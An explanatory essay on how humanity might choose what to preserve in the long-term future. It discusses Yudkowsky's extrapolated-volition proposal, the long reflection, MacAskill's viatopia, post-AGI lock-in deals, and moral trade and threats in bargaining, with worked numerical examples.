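The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same rule, the AI would need less agreement to stop music from disappearing than to create vastly more of it.

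Yudkowsky had doubts about this rule before he published it. He added a note saying that the essay had gone out of date in two days, because he now worried that requiring agreement might make the procedure too hard to replace. He intended the procedure only as a starting point that could be replaced with something better if people would want that.

The proposal's greatest attraction is that people can accept it without first agreeing about what is good. Arbital compares two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments are the way to find out. Both would object to an AI that had the other's number built in, but not to one that could weigh the evidence. Similarly, a hedonist and an art lover might both accept the procedure, each expecting it to prove them right.

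People who disagree about moral questions can't settle them by measurement, as physicists can, so more thought might drive them further apart. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place in directions one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but nearly two miles apart after 100 miles. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which of the countless possible experiences were best. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that even one person's conclusions might depend on something as minor as the order in which they learned a set of facts.

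Arbital proposes that the AI should not intervene where people's volitions disagree. It should stop a paperclip-maker from killing everyone, because nearly everybody would want it to, but it should not choose anyone's pizza toppings. This rule is harder to apply to whether the next galaxy should be filled with hedonium, because two groups can't both have the whole galaxy. If reflection doesn't resolve their disagreement, they still need a way to divide the galaxy.

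It is also unclear whose volitions to include. Arbital includes every living human and no animals, leaving the protection of animals to people who care about them. A commenter replied that one could just as well include everyone who has ever lived, or weight people by their present influence, and that none of these choices is neutral enough to end the argument.

Arbital also considers the possibility that 90 per cent of people, even after all this reflection, would want a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. Its suggested safeguard has several steps:

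1. The AI works out what everyone would want.
2. It works out whether the people who contributed to the project would, on reflection, find that result too horrible to allow.
3. If they would, it starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would disregard other people's welfare or wishes if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes decide whether to accept the new result, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down.

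This safeguard seems sensible, but it makes concern for others a condition of taking part. The designers have therefore already decided that a good future needs such concern, so the procedure can't be used to find out whether it does.

A person could also check the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. Yudkowsky discusses such a "Last Judge", who could only approve the outcome or stop it. The judge might catch a disastrous malfunction. But an American judge in 1800, shown the United States in 2000, might have stopped it because of interracial marriage. Yudkowsky expects that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies us, so the judge would have to distinguish moral progress from moral collapse after one look.

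The things he hopes the procedure would protect include love, laughter, fairness, fun, compassion and "juvenile mischief". On whether it would bring out the best in people, he writes, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

### Taking time to think

People could do the reflecting themselves instead of asking an AI to predict the result of thousands of years of reflection. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in his book *The Precipice* that humanity should first reach existential security, which *What is existential security?* quotes him describing as a place "where existential risk is low and stays low". An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Humanity would then undertake a long reflection on what is worth doing, and only afterwards try to achieve it.

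In an interview quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years before anyone settled the stars. Other estimates of the time needed range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to millions of years, according to the reference article *Long reflection*.

The best argument for waiting is that it would take up so little of the future. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would use a hundred-thousandth of that time. If the delay lowered the chance of losing half the future's value by even one percentage point, the expected gain would be about 500 times the loss, provided the delay did no harm beyond the lost time.

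Stocker doubts that it would be. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and creating one is the kind of decision people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. The same is true of altering human brains so that people can reflect better. Hanson (2021) also rejected the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, and *Long reflection* attributes the same objection to him and Stocker.

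Keeping the peace for 10,000 years would be hard too. About 500 generations would have to give up opportunities for the sake of people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. If whoever left first could claim the most stars, each group would have a reason to leave before its rivals, and fear that others were about to leave would strengthen that reason. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this, which would reintroduce the dangers of Bostrom's singleton.

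Computers might shorten the wait. Stocker cites estimates that a planet-sized computer could repeat all human thought to date in about a millionth of a second. But people would have to avoid making a disastrous choice before they could build one, and it would help only if more calculation could settle moral questions, which Stocker suspects it can't. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that good ways of life may conflict, as classical and Christian ideals have for two thousand years, in which case no amount of thought will find one that everybody should adopt.

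He also worries that philosophers might defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle did when he justified slavery. If a civilisation had reached its long reflection by creating and deleting trillions of conscious AIs, its philosophers might be slow to conclude that those AIs had mattered.

A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* worried instead that people may reason well only under competitive pressure. European habits of inquiry, for instance, spread largely because other societies were conquered or adopted them to avoid conquest. If so, removing competition to let people think calmly might make their thinking worse.

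Reflection also needs people who want to know the answer. A Prospect review of MacAskill's work says that a society able to improve its morals should encourage "reason, reflection and empathy". People content to replay their best hour would never start debating whether to stop. An unconscious panel might debate the question, but it would lack the most important evidence if Sinhababu is right that we learn pleasure is good by attending to how it feels. Curiosity, and perhaps consciousness and empathy, would have to survive until the reflection began, so this proposal needs at least a temporary list of qualities to preserve.

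### Keeping good futures within reach

MacAskill has since proposed a more general aim that doesn't require stopping everything else to think. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. He compares us to people lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but can see that climbing to higher ground would help.

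His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. To help a society choose well, he adds that people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, many different futures should remain possible, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

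Aiming to keep good futures open is more practical than a 10,000-year pause and more useful than dealing with each urgent problem as it arises. If people have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to prepare for its dangers, they can ask which choice leaves more good futures open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists some steps that might help, such as making commitments explicitly temporary.

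The weakness of MacAskill's proposal is that people can't keep every option open. If a society lets anyone remove their own capacity for boredom, that capacity may disappear within a few generations. Forbidding its removal would rule out the future that hedonists most want. Stability can also conflict with openness, because arrangements that are hard to overturn are themselves partly locked in. Someone also has to decide which arguments count as better. MacAskill's conditions are far less specific than a list of essential qualities, but they still favour some values over others.

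He seems to accept this. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him writing that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The same essay criticises him for paying too little attention to conscience and for treating the needs and views of people alive today as negligible. A tolerant civilisation that explored every moral idea might still override the objections of people who thought some experiments were wrong.

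Postponing every permanent commitment could also lead to the kind of lock-in it is meant to prevent. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of using AI to gain complete dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, but they could instead agree now to have 5,000 each.

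Suppose each country cares equally about every tenfold increase in its resources. An even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 is then only as good to it as a guaranteed 100, because 100 is two tenfold steps from each. An equal division would give it 5,000. Even a country with a 90 per cent chance of winning should accept that, since its gamble is worth only about 4,000. But the surer a country is of winning, the less it will agree to share. At 99 per cent its gamble is worth about 9,100, so it would give up no more than about 900 units. Once it has won, it has no reason to share, and its values, whatever they are, will determine the future.

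Some agreements therefore have to be made before people have done the reflection that ought to guide them. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests safeguards, such as limiting the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake and requiring people to show that they understand what they are signing. An agreement to share resources fixes much less than a list of values does, because each side can keep thinking about what to do with its share. But it would be very difficult to enforce, because each country would be tempted to break it if it gained a decisive lead.

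### Trading with people who disagree

If reflection leaves people divided, they may still be able to bargain. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research on Moral Trade* (2015) describes Ord's idea of moral trade, an arrangement that everyone involved considers an improvement. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops dropping litter, both think the world is better.

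Some trades could cover most of the universe. Suppose many people would be nearly as happy with one wonderful galaxy as with a billion, while a minority of utilitarians thinks that twice as many galaxies are twice as good. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians everything else, and each group would get almost all it wanted. Partly because of considerations like these, MacAskill came to expect that a future in which humanity survives will achieve on average 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent.

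Bargaining is harder when both sides want as much as they can get. Suppose that only pleasure has value on view A, and only rich lives, full of friendship, discovery and art, have value on view B. Each view's scores run from 0, for a future with no value on that view, to 1, for the best use of all resources. The last column gives the average score for someone who thinks the two views are equally likely to be right and treats the best future on each as equally good.

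| Use of resources | Value on A | Value on B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All rich lives | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| Half hedonium, half rich lives | 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.5025 |
| All very pleasant rich lives | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| 32% hedonium, 68% very pleasant rich lives | 0.592 | 0.646 | 0.619 |

Dividing the resources equally is slightly worse in expectation than filling the universe with rich lives. But it secures about half of the possible value whichever view is right, whereas a universe of hedonium would be worth nothing if B is right.

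Very pleasant rich lives have the highest expected value because they do fairly well on both views. They remain the best of these options for anyone who thinks the probability that A is right is between about 11 and 61 per cent. Below that range, ordinary rich lives would be better, and above it, hedonium would be.

But a supporter of A who was guaranteed an equal share would refuse to fill the universe with very pleasant rich lives, because that outcome is worth 0.4 on view A and an equal division is worth 0.505. They would agree only if at least 17.5 per cent of the resources went to hedonium. If hedonium took more than about 47 per cent, supporters of B would do better with the equal division. Both sides gain from any share in between, such as the one in the last row of the table. So bargaining can improve on an equal division and still fall short of what an impartial person unsure between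 the views would choose.

These gains depend on the invented score of 0.4. If hedonium produces pleasure a thousand times more efficiently than a human life does, even a very pleasant rich life might score only 0.02 on view A. No mixture would then be better for both sides than the equal division. With the other numbers unchanged, the compromise helps only if it scores at least about 0.06 on A. Forethought is pessimistic about such cases because, when each view favours as much as possible of one very specific thing, there may be no use of resources that suits both.

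People who agree about a great deal can still find it hard to trade with each other. Two groups that both value worship most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The same might be true of a hedonist who wants uniform bliss and one who wants varied bliss.

### Threats and unequal power

Trade makes both sides better off, but bargaining can also include threats. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice is indifferent to it, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. Bob would then be worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gave in.

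Arbital describes a rule under which even a tiny group could do this to everyone else. Suppose that if negotiations fail, a person chosen at random decides everything. One per cent of people really want to create a hell, which would be 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If a heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, failed negotiations have an expected value of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

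The other 99 per cent would rather have an empty future than risk what would happen if talks failed, so the 1 per cent could demand all the resources in the universe in return for not making a hell. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was more than enough reason to reject the rule.

What gets preserved also depends on how power is distributed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, well-informed rivals should settle roughly in proportion to each side's chance of winning a fight, which conflicts with the idea that everyone deserves an equal say. If only a few people have power, a view that almost everyone else holds may not be represented. Under majority rule, though, a majority could forbid something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. Art could disappear this way if most people came to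 see it as a waste of materials.

A bargain that protected minorities would need people who were willing to respect what others wanted even when they could take it by force, or institutions strong enough to make them. That willingness is close to what Carlsmith calls niceness. The traders in the civilisation without concern could bargain well with anyone who had something to offer or could harm them, but a chicken can't do either, and neither can a mind built never to complain. Such creatures would benefit only if someone in the bargain cared enough to give up part of their own share for them.
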